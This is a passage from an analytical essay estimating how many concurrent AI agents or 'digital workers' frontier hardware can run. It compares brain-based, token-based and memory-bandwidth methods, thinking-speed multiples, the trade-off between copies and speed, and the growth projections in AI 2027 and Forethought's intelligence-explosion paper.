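- Calculate how many GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, or their equivalents that memory would allow manufacturers to make.
- Multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at the same time.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes the result as 33 million to 171 million concurrent agents running frontier models, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model.

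For the last step, Li used serving benchmarks and the cost of an hour of agent work. A serving benchmark measures how many users or agents a machine can handle. The one from Artificial Analysis replays real coding-agent sessions to find the largest number of agents the hardware can serve while meeting the standards of a commercial service. Outsiders can run such tests only on models they can download, and the makers of closed models don't publish comparable figures, which is presumably why Li also needed the hourly costs.

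The number of agents depends heavily on the model. Li and Bye calculate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model that anyone can download. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark result of 57.5 concurrent agents per GB300. If Li used a rate close to that, the projected hardware would amount to about 33 million GB300-equivalents, and each would run only one to five agents on a frontier model.

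Li and Bye also convert their agents into full-time employees, based only on hours worked. An agent that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour week. The 33 million to 171 million agents would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

The leading developers would run only part of this worldwide total. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If the three companies kept that share and used all of it to run agents, they could run about 7 million to 51 million agents in total.

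The totals also describe how many agents the hardware could run, which may be more than customers want. Li and Bye calculate that if companies used only a fifth of the compute for paying customers, at current prices, they would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. If recent growth continues, the leading developers' revenues would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either revenue grows faster than it has been, prices fall, or some of the capacity goes unused. Delays in building data centers could also keep some of the chips out of use for a while.

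AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many research agents a company could run, but the number depends on how fast the company chooses to run each one.

### Several answers for the same hardware

Much of the disagreement between these methods comes from applying them to different hardware. They can be compared on the same hardware using Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used 10²⁵ FLOP a day in 2025 to produce 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 5.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

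| What one worker-day requires | FLOP per worker-day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 24 hours | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 116,000 |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 8 hours | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 347,000 |
| METR tasks, high token use (8 million) | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 million |
| METR tasks, low token use (800,000) | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 24 million |
| RE-Bench runs (500,000 tokens) | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 38 million |
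| Human thinking speed, 8 hours (240,000 tokens) | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 80 million |

Epoch AI describes the brain-based figure as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its published numbers, 7 million and 116,000, differ by a factor of about 60. The top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of about 690.

A factor of three in that gap comes only from how the calculations define a worker. The usual brain calculation assumes a brain that runs for 24 hours a day, while the token calculation assumes a worker who thinks for eight. A copy that runs around the clock therefore counts as one worker in the first row and three in the second, so the 80 million workers at human thinking speed are only about 26 million copies running continuously. Li and Bye use a larger factor, 4.2, because they also assume that human employees don't work weekends.

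The remaining factor of 230 reflects a real difference. When GPT-5 generates text at the speed of human thought, it uses about 4.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second, compared with the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thought would probably match a brain. The METR data suggest that GPT-5 gets less done than a person at that speed, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the brain estimate is far too high. GPT-5 needed between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person would think in the same working time. Allowing for those extra tokens, it used between 1.5 × 10¹³ and 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to keep up with one human programmer.

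That is within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Assuming an eight-hour day for both, the brain-based estimate of 347,000 is about a seventh of the lowest estimate from METR's tasks. I'd have expected a larger gap, since the two calculations have so little in common.

The figures in the table from METR's tasks deserve the most weight because they measure the computation used to do a piece of work, not just to generate text, but they cover only software. They also have to include the tokens used in failed attempts. If a model succeeds at half its attempts and the failures use as many tokens as the successes, each finished task takes twice as many tokens as a single attempt, so leaving out the failures would double the estimated number of copies.

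Memory could shift any of these numbers. Suppose OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents were all H200s, which have the same computing power as H100s but more memory. Wccftech gives 1.4 concurrent agents for each H200, so they would run about 670,000 agents, equal to 2 million people working eight hours a day. Now suppose that OpenAI had the same computing power in GB300s. Each is worth about two and a half H100s for 8-bit arithmetic, so there would be some 192,000 of them, running 11 million agents and equal to 33 million people. The FLOP are the same in both cases, yet the workforce is 16 times larger in the second. (This uses a different model from GPT-5, so it's only a rough check on the table.)

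The amount of hardware contributes little to the overall uncertainty. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's total stock runs from 800,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than a factor of two. The share of theoretical performance that the chips achieve could vary by a factor of six, as could the FLOP per token, though data on ChatGPT's usage limit their combined error. Tokens per worker-day vary by a factor of 33 in the table, and Carlsmith's range for the brain covers a factor of 10,000. Better data on how much computation a finished piece of work takes would therefore narrow the estimates much more than better data on chip sales.

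### What an expert would cost to run

The figures in the table all describe either GPT-5 or a hypothetical machine that matches the brain. To convert them into a number of experts, a forecaster also has to decide how much computation an expert-level system would need. Nobody can measure this before such a system exists, so forecasters mostly assume it would need as much as current systems do. Chan and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Li's estimate also describes today's models, so it gives a number of experts only if expert-level systems need similar hardware.

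The brain and training-compute methods don't derive their computation requirements from existing models, but in practice they make a similar assumption. Their estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second range from slightly below to about 70 times the computation GPT-5 used in matching a programmer on METR's tasks. All four methods would badly overestimate the workforce if the first expert-level systems needed thousands of times more computation than current ones.

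How running costs change as models improve makes a huge difference to long-range forecasts. Start with Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4, and imagine a successor trained with 10,000 times as much compute, on hardware 10,000 times as powerful:

- If each token costs the same as before, the new hardware can run 3 billion copies. Aschenbrenner assumed roughly constant costs, partly because GPT-4 was cheaper to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had been at its release.
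- If developers expand the parameters and the training data equally, each grows 100-fold. A token then costs 100 times as much, and the hardware can run 30 million copies. Davidson used this rule for GPT-4's successors.
- If the cost of a token rises in proportion to training compute, the number of copies stays at 300,000.

On the evidence so far, compute per token hasn't risen much, if at all. Epoch AI's estimate of 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token for GPT-5 is below the 1 trillion that Davidson assumed for GPT-4. But compute per token is the wrong quantity to hold constant if newer models also write more tokens. Much of the recent progress has come from letting models reason at length before they answer, so a model that uses little compute per token can still use a lot per task.

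Developers can often get better performance from an existing model by spending more computation each time they run it. Davidson infers that the first system able to do every research task may need a huge amount of computation per task. In that case the AI workforce would start out smaller than the human one, even though AI could in principle do all of the work.

Such a shortage might not last. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance on benchmarks of math, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023. At that rate, a system that was 100 times too expensive would become affordable in a little under two years.

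Whether the AI workforce mattered much for research would depend on how much computation each AI expert needed. If an expert needed 100 times as much as the workers in Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI's 2025 hardware could have run 70,000 experts instead of 7 million workers. That is still seven times the combined staff of the leading developers. If an expert needed 1,000 times as much, the hardware could have run 7,000, fewer than those companies already employ.

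## What a thinking-speed multiple measures

The number of copies a data center can run depends on how fast each copy has to be, so forecasters usually give the two figures together. They express the speed as a multiple of human thought:

thinking-speed multiple = tokens per second from one copy ÷ tokens per second of human thought

An AI copy's speed is easy to measure, but the speed of human thought is mostly a convention, and forecasters have chosen rates for it that differ by a factor of eight.

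### The human rate

A chart in the scenario *AI 2027* uses 10 words a second as human thinking speed, so a system producing 500 words a second runs at 50 times human speed. Epoch AI uses 380 words a minute, or about 6.3 a second, which would make the same system 79 times as fast as a human.

The figure of 380 words a minute comes from a 2016 study by Korba, which Steinhardt cites in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*. People tend to think in flashes of a few words rather than in complete sentences. Korba put the rate at 380 counting only those words, and at about 4,200 if each flash is expanded into the full sentence it stands for. Steinhardt chose the lower figure because it is close to how fast people read and listen.

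The table compares the speeds of two systems with several human rates. One system is Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's leading model in September 2026, which generates 62.2 tokens a second according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. The other is the hypothetical system that produces 500 words a second.

| Human rate | Words per minute | Claude Fable 5.1 | 500 words per second |
|---|---|---|---|
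| Thought, as Aschenbrenner estimated it | 75 | 37× | 400× |
| Speaking | 160 | 17× | 188× |
| Reading | 300 | 9× | 100× |
| Thought, counting flashes of words | 380 | 7× | 79× |
| Thought, in *AI 2027* | 600 | 5× | 50× |
| Thought, expanded into full sentences | 4,200 | 0.7× | 7× |

Depending on which row of the table is used, Claude Fable 5.1 thinks 37 times as fast as a person or somewhat slower than one. No forecaster in this debate uses the full-sentence rate, but there's a case for it, because language models have mostly reasoned in written-out sentences. Steinhardt similarly notes that models are verbose, so a word from a model accomplishes less than a word of human thought. On the other hand, a model's output often includes finished code or arguments with references, which people produce much more slowly than they think.

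Converting words to tokens also adds some uncertainty. Steinhardt used the standard four tokens for every three words, but suspected that two tokens per word might be more realistic, which would raise the human rate in tokens and cut every multiple by a third. The safest way to compare two forecasts is to convert both from multiples into tokens per second.

A model can also have a high multiple without being able to do the work. The fastest model in Steinhardt's 2023 tests was Pythia-70M, a tiny research model that generated about 32,000 tokens a minute, 64 times the rate he used for human thinking. A speed comparison is meaningful only for tasks that both the model and the person can do.

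### Why speed costs copies

A model generates tokens one at a time because each token depends on those before it. Copies that run together in a batch share each read of the model's parameters, but each extra copy adds its own KV cache, which the chips must also read before any copy gets its next token.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example using Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters occupy 500 gigabytes, each user's cache averages about 0.28 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576,000 gigabytes a second. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, its formulas give these theoretical speeds:

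- With 100 users, each gets about 1,090 tokens a second, and the rack produces 109,000 in total.
- With 869 users, each gets about 770, and the rack produces 670,000.
- With 1,738 users, each gets about 380, and the rack still produces 670,000.

Going from 100 users to 869 raises total output sixfold and cuts each user's speed by only 30%. Beyond 869 users, the chips are doing arithmetic as fast as they can, so additional users divide the same output.

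An operator can speed up the copies by shrinking the batch, but only up to a point, because the chips must read the parameters even for a small batch. Spreading the model over more chips can speed the copies up further, because each chip reads a smaller part of the model at the same time. In principle, ten times as many chips could read the parameters in a tenth of the time.

In practice, the chips also have to exchange intermediate results for every token, and spreading the model over more chips doesn't speed up those exchanges. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related model, and found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per token. That delay alone would limit a copy to about 200 tokens a second, however many chips it ran on.

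Speculative decoding raises this limit. A small "draft" model guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass. If the main model accepts three tokens at a time, the delay occurs once for every three tokens, and the limit rises to 600 tokens a second.

A thinking-speed multiple is based only on output, so it greatly understates a model's speed on a job that consists mostly of reading. A model can process all of its input tokens in parallel. By Epoch AI's formulas, 8,000 input tokens, or about 6,000 words, take about a millisecond of the rack's computing time, while a person would need 20 minutes to read them.

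Steinhardt's rule of thumb is that an operator can run a copy *k*² times faster by replacing *k*³ copies with one, which cuts total output by a factor of *k*. If *k* is 5, the operator replaces 125 copies running at five times human speed with one running at 125 times human speed, and total output falls to a fifth of what it was.

Steinhardt seems to misapply the rule. He starts with 1.8 million copies at five times human speed and writes that a fifth as many could run at 125 times human speed, so that 360,000 agents could each do a year's work in three days. But by his rule, the number of copies should fall by a factor of 125, to 14,400. Those copies would need 2.4 months to do 360,000 years of work.

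Anthropic now sells this trade-off as a fast mode, which according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* runs up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much per token. At top speed, a fast copy therefore costs five times as much per hour, so the budget for 100 standard copies would pay for 20 fast ones. Steinhardt's rule predicts 25, which is surprisingly close given that prices depend on what customers will pay as well as on running costs.

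### Copies and speeds in AI 2027

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 works through the trade-off for a chip he expected a leading developer to have in 2027. Each chip would have 17.8 terabytes of memory and read 720 terabytes a second, about 200 times as much as an H100. The model has 10 trillion parameters, stored in 5 terabytes. Dean calculates what 1,000 of these chips could do at two extremes.

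- **Many slow copies.** Each chip holds a whole model. Besides the parameters, Dean reserves 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 for caches. A copy with 20,000 tokens of context needs 25 gigabytes, so 440 copies fit on a chip. The chip reads 16 terabytes for each round of tokens, which it can do 45 times a second. In total, 440,000 copies run at 45 tokens a second.
- **Few fast copies.** Ten chips share one model and run only ten copies of it. They read about 5.3 terabytes per round at a combined 7,200 terabytes a second. The 1,000 chips form 100 such groups, so 1,000 copies run at about 1,350 tokens a second.

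If a human thinks at 10 words a second, the slow copies think at 3.4 times human speed and the fast ones at about 100 times. Each fast copy is 30 times as fast as a slow one, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Under Steinhardt's rule, a 30-fold speedup would reduce the number of copies by a factor of only about 160.

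Almost all of the lost output comes from running such small batches. If each group of ten chips ran 440 copies instead of ten, it would read 16 terabytes per round at 7,200 terabytes a second, so each copy would produce 450 tokens a second. All the chips together would run 44,000 copies and produce 20 million tokens a second. That is the same total as at the slow extreme, but each copy would run ten times as fast.

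This seems to have no drawback only because Dean assumes that communication between the ten chips causes no delay. At 1,350 tokens a second, each token takes 0.74 milliseconds. If the 5-millisecond delay that Epoch AI found were added to each token, those copies would slow to about 170 tokens a second, while the slow copies would drop only from 45 to 37. Dean's chips might have much shorter delays than today's racks, because each chip is as large as 60 H100s and a model would need fewer connections between chips. He writes that his curves don't fully account for communication but doubts that it would change them much, and the fast end of the forecast depends on his being right.

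Dean then projects how many research agents the company would run in each quarter of 2027 if it spent 6% of its computing power on them. He assumes the company values more copies and more speed about equally. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| 2027 | Chips | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Multiple at 10 words per second | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4,000 | 300,000 | 230 | 17× | 69 million |
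| Second quarter | 6,000 | 400,000 | 290 | 22× | 116 million |
| Third quarter | 8,000 | 500,000 | 360 | 27× | 180 million |
| Fourth quarter | 10,000 | 600,000 | 430 | 32× | 258 million |

The scenario uses different numbers from the table. In March 2027, its fictional company runs 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed, and in September it runs 300,000 at 50 times. These workforces would produce 80 million and 200 million tokens a second, not far above the table's 69 million and 180 million for the same quarters. The company runs fewer, faster copies than in the table, on roughly the same hardware.

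The forecast's summary is harder to reconcile with the table. It gives 1 million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, while the table gives 600,000 at about 32 times. The summary's figures amount to 667 million tokens a second, 2.6 times the table's total. A different balance between copies and speed can't explain the gap, because the summary has both more copies and a higher speed. The table is better to quote because it is closer to Dean's calculation.

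### Speeds in late 2026

Leading models run well below the speeds in Dean's table, at least for customers. Claude Fable 5.1 runs at 62.2 tokens a second, Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 (*Claude Debuts Another Opus*), and the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 78.1 (*DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*). If a human thinks at 10 words a second, these models are four to six times as fast. At Steinhardt's 380 words a minute, they are six to nine times as fast, so all three have already passed his median forecast of five times human speed for 2030.

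Opus 5 also has a fast mode that runs at roughly 2.5 times its standard speed, or about 130 tokens a second. Dean's table lists 230 for the first quarter of 2027.

The gap reflects how companies choose to use their hardware more than what the hardware can do. Epoch AI estimates that customers will tolerate about 35 tokens a second, and a developer short of chips has good reason not to go much faster, because running copies more slowly lets it serve more people. It could still run its own research agents at a different speed.

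A model's speed can also change after its release. A comment on *What will GPT-2030 look like?* describes tracking data in which one version of GPT-4 ran at about 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after release and about 1,200 later. Its thinking-speed multiple fell by more than half, even though the quality of its thinking hadn't changed.

Some less capable models that are commercially available already run at very high speeds. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) ranked Inception's Mercury 2 first in June, at 1,075 tokens a second. If a human thinks at 10 words a second, that is about 80 times human speed, well above the 50 times that *AI 2027* gives its September 2027 workforce. The model in the scenario, however, can do expert research at such speeds.

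### From tokens to finished work

A research manager cares about when a task is finished, which depends on more than token speed. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* calculates the time a model takes on a test task by dividing the number of tokens it writes by its speed. GPT-6 Luna takes 0.6 minutes per task on a low-effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports 19.2 minutes for GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting, 32 times as long. Commercial models rarely differ that much in tokens per second, so most of the gap probably comes from Astra writing more tokens per task. Astra also scores near the top of Artificial Analysis' index, so the extra tokens may not be wasted.

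Models of similar ability can also differ in how many tokens they use for the same work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on a set of coding tasks at about 60% of the cost, mainly because it used fewer tokens. The two models had the same basic prices per token. If they also generated tokens at the same speed, Astra would take roughly 60% as long to finish, even though both would have the same thinking-speed multiple.

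Models have often needed many more tokens than people to do the same work. A model might need as many as GPT-5 did (100,000 to 1 million for an hour's software work) and generate them at Claude Fable 5.1's speed. Its multiple would be seven by Epoch AI's human rate, but it would take between 27 minutes and four and a half hours to finish work that takes a person an hour. Splitting the task among several copies would help if the parts didn't depend on one another.

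The scenario makes some allowance for this. Its 200,000 copies are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times faster because about four copies work together as each coder, as AI 2027's *Footnotes* explains. At 30 times human speed, an hour of the coder's work takes two minutes, in which four copies generate 192,000 tokens. That is toward the lower end of GPT-5's range. This calculation assumes that the four copies can divide up the work without having to wait for one another.

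Working hours have the opposite effect, because an AI that runs day and night works three times as long as a person with an eight-hour day. The investor Tomasz Tunguz describes the 3.14 agent-workdays per researcher that OpenAI reported in August as one engineer supervising three shifts of machine time, "not three times smarter thinking." A single agent running nonstop would account for nearly all of the 3.14 workdays.

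Forecasters don't always say whether a multiple includes this factor. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies run at 50 times human speed, and so "a year passes every week" inside the company. That year counts every hour, so in human working years of 2,000 hours, each copy would do more than four years of thinking in a week. A note to the scenario's darker ending applies the same arithmetic to AI systems running at 200 times human speed, which could go through a century of institutions, ideologies and scientific revolutions in six months. This holds only if such history requires nothing beyond thinking and communicating, since a scientific revolution that needs a new telescope, for example, would take longer.

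An agent also has to wait for the programs it uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations in which the model took about 40 minutes per task on a computer-use test, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another benchmark, Astra finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as Sol, partly because OpenAI had improved the software that connects the model to the computer. Engineers can therefore shorten tasks without making a model generate tokens faster.

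Mistakes can cost more time than all of this. Suppose an agent with the 46% success rate that OpenAI reported for October works at 30 times human speed on a three-hour task, and a person spends half an hour checking each attempt:

- One attempt takes 6 minutes, plus 30 minutes of checking.
- At a 46% success rate, the agent needs about 2.2 attempts on average, if each attempt has the same independent chance of success.
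- The finished task takes 78 minutes, which is 2.3 times as fast as a person.

Almost all of that time is human checking, so a faster agent would hardly help. The scenario has the same problem on a larger scale, because people need several days to double-check what its AI does in one.

Faster copies need supervision more often. If a model needs steering after three eight-hour days of human-speed work, in line with Steinhardt's guess for 2030, a copy at five times human speed needs attention about every five hours, and one at 125 times needs it about every 12 minutes. A supervisor who took ten minutes to respond would leave the faster copy idle almost half the time.

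### A proof and a training run

These effects can be combined in a rough formula. Suppose a task takes a person *H* hours of thinking and *W* hours of waiting for something that AI can't hurry. If a copy has a multiple of *m* and needs *x* times as many tokens as the person, then:

completion speedup = (*H* + *W*) ÷ (*H* × *x* ÷ *m* + *W*)

Mathematics comes closest to a task with no waiting. Steinhardt picked it out as a field that AI could greatly accelerate, because mathematicians can work purely by thinking and writing, and can tell when they have proved a theorem. If a proof takes a person 100 hours of thought, a copy at 30 times human speed that thinks as economically as the person finds it in 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the copy needs ten times as many tokens, perhaps because it explores more dead ends, it takes 33 hours and is only three times as fast. So even when a task is all thinking,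 the multiple equals the speedup only if the copy needs no more tokens than a person would. (If the copy can't find the key idea at all, its speed is irrelevant.)

An AI researcher might spend two hours designing an experiment and then wait eight hours for a model to train. A copy at 30 times human speed designs the experiment in four minutes, but the training still takes eight hours, so the copy finishes 1.24 times as fast as the researcher. Raising its multiple from 30 to 100 would save less than three minutes, and even an infinitely fast copy would finish only 1.25 times as fast.

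Working overnight makes much more difference here than thinking quickly. The researcher completes one experiment per working day. A copy that thinks at human speed but never stops could complete 2.4 in 24 hours, and at 30 times human speed it could complete just under three. It could also design other experiments while it waits, if the company has spare chips to run them on.

Coding falls between the two, since programmers wait for programs to build and tests to run. A copy with a multiple of 60 that needed no extra tokens could meet the superhuman coder's 30-fold speed requirement only if unavoidable waiting took up less than about eight minutes of the best engineer's eight-hour day.

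## How trends in hardware and efficiency enlarge the workforce

A number of copies and a thinking-speed multiple describe what a company's hardware can do on a particular date. Most forecasts concern a later date, when the company will have more chips and its engineers will have found cheaper ways to run the same model. To project a headcount forward, forecasters return to the division that produced it (inference compute over compute per worker) and estimate how fast each part is changing:

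workers after *t* years = workers now × (*h* × *s* × *e*)ᵗ

Each year, the company's total computing power grows by a factor of *h*, the share of it used to run workers grows by a factor of *s*, and algorithmic efficiency gains cut the computation needed for the same work by a factor of *e*. If computing power doubles and the computation needed halves each year, while the share stays the same, the company can run four times as many workers after one year and 16 times as many after two.

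The formula only projects the number of AI workers of a kind that already exists. It can project growth from millions of GPT-5-level programmers to billions, but it doesn't predict whether they will become more skilled. Forecasters estimate separately when expert-level workers will arrive, usually from the length of tasks that models can complete.

### A leading company's computing power

In his April 2025 compute forecast for AI 2027, Dean expected the leading company's computing power to grow by a factor of 3.4 each year through 2027. He assumed that chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year and that manufacturers would produce 1.65 times as many of them, so the world's stock of computing power would grow by a factor of about 2.25 each year. He also expected the leading company's share of that stock to grow by a factor of 1.5 each year.

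Growth in 2025 was slightly faster than that. According to OpenAI, the electrical power of its data centers roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so computing power grew faster than electricity use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then 1.7 million over the same period, growing about fourfold each year. Dean estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 at the end of 2024. At his growth rate, it would have reached 1.56 million a year later, about 10% below Epoch AI's estimate.

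In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* projected roughly another fourfold increase for that year. OpenAI's president had testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute, triple its 2025 spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending is growing faster, quadrupling each year, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

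The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A forecaster who uses fourfold annual growth for a leading company is therefore assuming that it will keep taking a larger share of the world's chips.

### The share spent on running workers

OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving its products, after devoting a larger share to research in 2024. Because about half already goes to running models, that share can at most double. If the company's hardware grows fourfold a year, six months of buying chips provides the same increase.

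An AI research workforce has more room to grow because it starts from a smaller share of compute. In Dean's scenario, an AI company spends 6% of its compute on running research agents in 2027, compared with 35% on their experiments and 20% on generating training data. The company could run ten times as many agents by raising the 6% to 60%, but it would have to cut most of the experiments the agents are meant to run.

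This share can rise very quickly for a short time. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured OpenAI researchers' agent use at the prices customers pay. If agents started at 1% of the company's compute, and neither the hardware nor the cost of running them changed, monthly doubling would bring them to 100% in less than seven months. Long-range projections therefore usually hold the share constant by setting *s* to 1.

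### The cost of a fixed level of performance

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from 900-fold a year to not at all, mostly because researchers measure the prices of different things.

The 13-fold yearly fall mentioned earlier comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), which tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks. The price fell much faster than average in one of its examples, which *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, for about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna got roughly the same score for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall in under 18 months, or at least 80-fold a year.

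An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. But the price of a token can fall much faster than the price of an answer, because newer models often write more tokens per question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounted for this by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price at the time. Among models that offered the best value when they appeared, the cost of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The fall was only about half as large across all models.

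Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the posted prices of 3,208 models fell much more slowly, roughly halving each year after adjusting for quality. The price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. The estimated rate of decline depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Dropping those whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the yearly rate by two-thirds of the original estimate.

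A company that wants many workers of a fixed ability will look for the cheapest model that can do the job, so the estimates based on the best-value models are more relevant than an average across all models on sale. They may still be too high when applied to workers, since a small, cheap model can match an older one on exam questions but do worse on a week-long project.

### Why price falls and hardware growth overlap

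Suppose a company runs 100 AI workers on 100 chips, then replaces the chips with 100 new ones that cost the same and are twice as fast. If nothing else changes, the company can now run 200 workers at half the price per worker. A forecaster who doubles the workforce once for the added computing power and again for the lower price counts the same improvement twice and gets 400 workers.

Actual prices also include a profit margin. If competition forces a developer to halve its prices, customers can buy twice as much work, but the developer's own chips can't run any more copies.

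To isolate gains from software, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and serve, since competition should keep profit margins on these thin. They then divided out hardware improvements, leaving algorithmic progress of about threefold a year. Tadepalli quotes their estimate for GPQA Diamond as 3.22-fold (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75) and notes that training efficiency has been improving at a similar rate.

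A forecaster can combine growth in computing power with algorithmic efficiency, or growth in spending with the fall in prices. With the rates above:

- A developer whose computing power grows fourfold can run 4 × 3 = 12 times as many workers after a year.
- A customer who triples spending while prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold can buy 15 to 30 times as much work.
- Mixing the two methods gives 4 × 10 = 40 times a year. After two years, the developer's projected workforce has grown 1,600-fold instead of 144-fold.

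Even the threefold figure may include some hardware progress, in memory and chip-to-chip connections. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, counts these alongside arithmetic and finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, about 1.8 times the growth in raw computing power. If the threefold estimate already included that 1.8-fold gain, software alone would have contributed only about 1.7-fold. This is only a rough lower figure because the two measurements cover different periods, but multiplying 4.6 by 3 could again count some of the same progress twice.

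### Forethought's 25-fold growth

The best-known estimate of this kind is by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in the 2025 paper on the intelligence explosion from Forethought, a research organization. They define AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to make the same contribution. Their estimate of its growth has two parts:

- **Inference efficiency, about 10-fold a year.** The computation used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and training algorithms become about three times as efficient. Effective training compute, the product of the two, therefore grows more than 10-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers use all of this progress to make models of the same ability cheaper to run.
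- **Inference compute, about 2.5-fold a year.** They base this mainly on the growing stock of Nvidia chips, and assume that the split between training and inference doesn't change.

Multiplying the two gives 25-fold growth a year. Research effort grows at this rate only if the share of inference compute spent on research stays constant and the extra compute runs more copies rather than giving each copy more time to reason. Research effort must also grow in proportion to the number of copies, an assumption they call reasonable but open to disagreement.

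They think 25-fold is probably too low. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, added another threefold gain per year, which would bring the total to 75-fold. A company could also use its gains to run smarter models, which they argue would often achieve more than a larger number of the old ones. Similarly, in 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, won a game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with advice from four world-class players.

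However, the 10-fold figure for efficiency looks too high. One piece of evidence for that figure is that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a general-knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to about $0.04 less than three years later. But that drop also reflects better chips and thinner margins, so multiplying it by the growth in inference compute counts the improvement in chips twice.

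Their other argument is that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of fixed ability. A footnote cites experiments with a simple board game in which 10 times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much computation at run time, which would support the claim. The footnote also gives the usual rule for language models, which implies a smaller saving. Under this rule, halving a model's parameters also halves the training data it needs, so training compute falls to a quarter but running costs fall only to a half. A 10-fold gain in effective training compute therefore makes the model only about 3.2 times cheaper to run, almost exactly what Gundlach and colleagues measured. Research effort would then grow about eightfold a year.

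MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider slower scenarios. In one, training compute and inference compute each grow 2.5-fold a year over a decade. They assume that algorithmic progress slows along with training compute, from threefold to twofold a year, so research effort grows about 12-fold a year. In their most conservative scenario, training compute has stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and research effort grows fivefold a year. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, so their main conclusion, that AI research effort is growing far faster than human effort, doesn't depend on the 25-fold figure. But the growth rate greatly affects the headcount for a particular year, since two years at 25-fold growth multiplies the workforce by 625, while two years at eightfold growth multiplies it by 64.

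### From 7 million workers to a billion

Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in 2025 is 7 million digital workers. If hardware grows fourfold a year, efficiency grows threefold a year and the share of hardware used to run workers stays constant, the workforce grows 12-fold a year. It would reach 84 million after one year and about 1 billion after two.

| Assumption | Hardware | Efficiency | After one year | After two years |
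|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates | 4× | 3× | 84 million | 1.0 billion |
| Efficiency at the low end of its 90% interval | 4× | 1.54× | 43 million | 266 million |
| Hardware grows only as fast as world chip sales | 2.5× | 3× | 53 million | 394 million |
| Both slow down | 2.5× | 2× | 35 million | 175 million |
| Efficiency gains all go into better models | 4× | 1× | 28 million | 112 million |
| Forethought's rates | 2.5× | 10× | 175 million | 4.4 billion |

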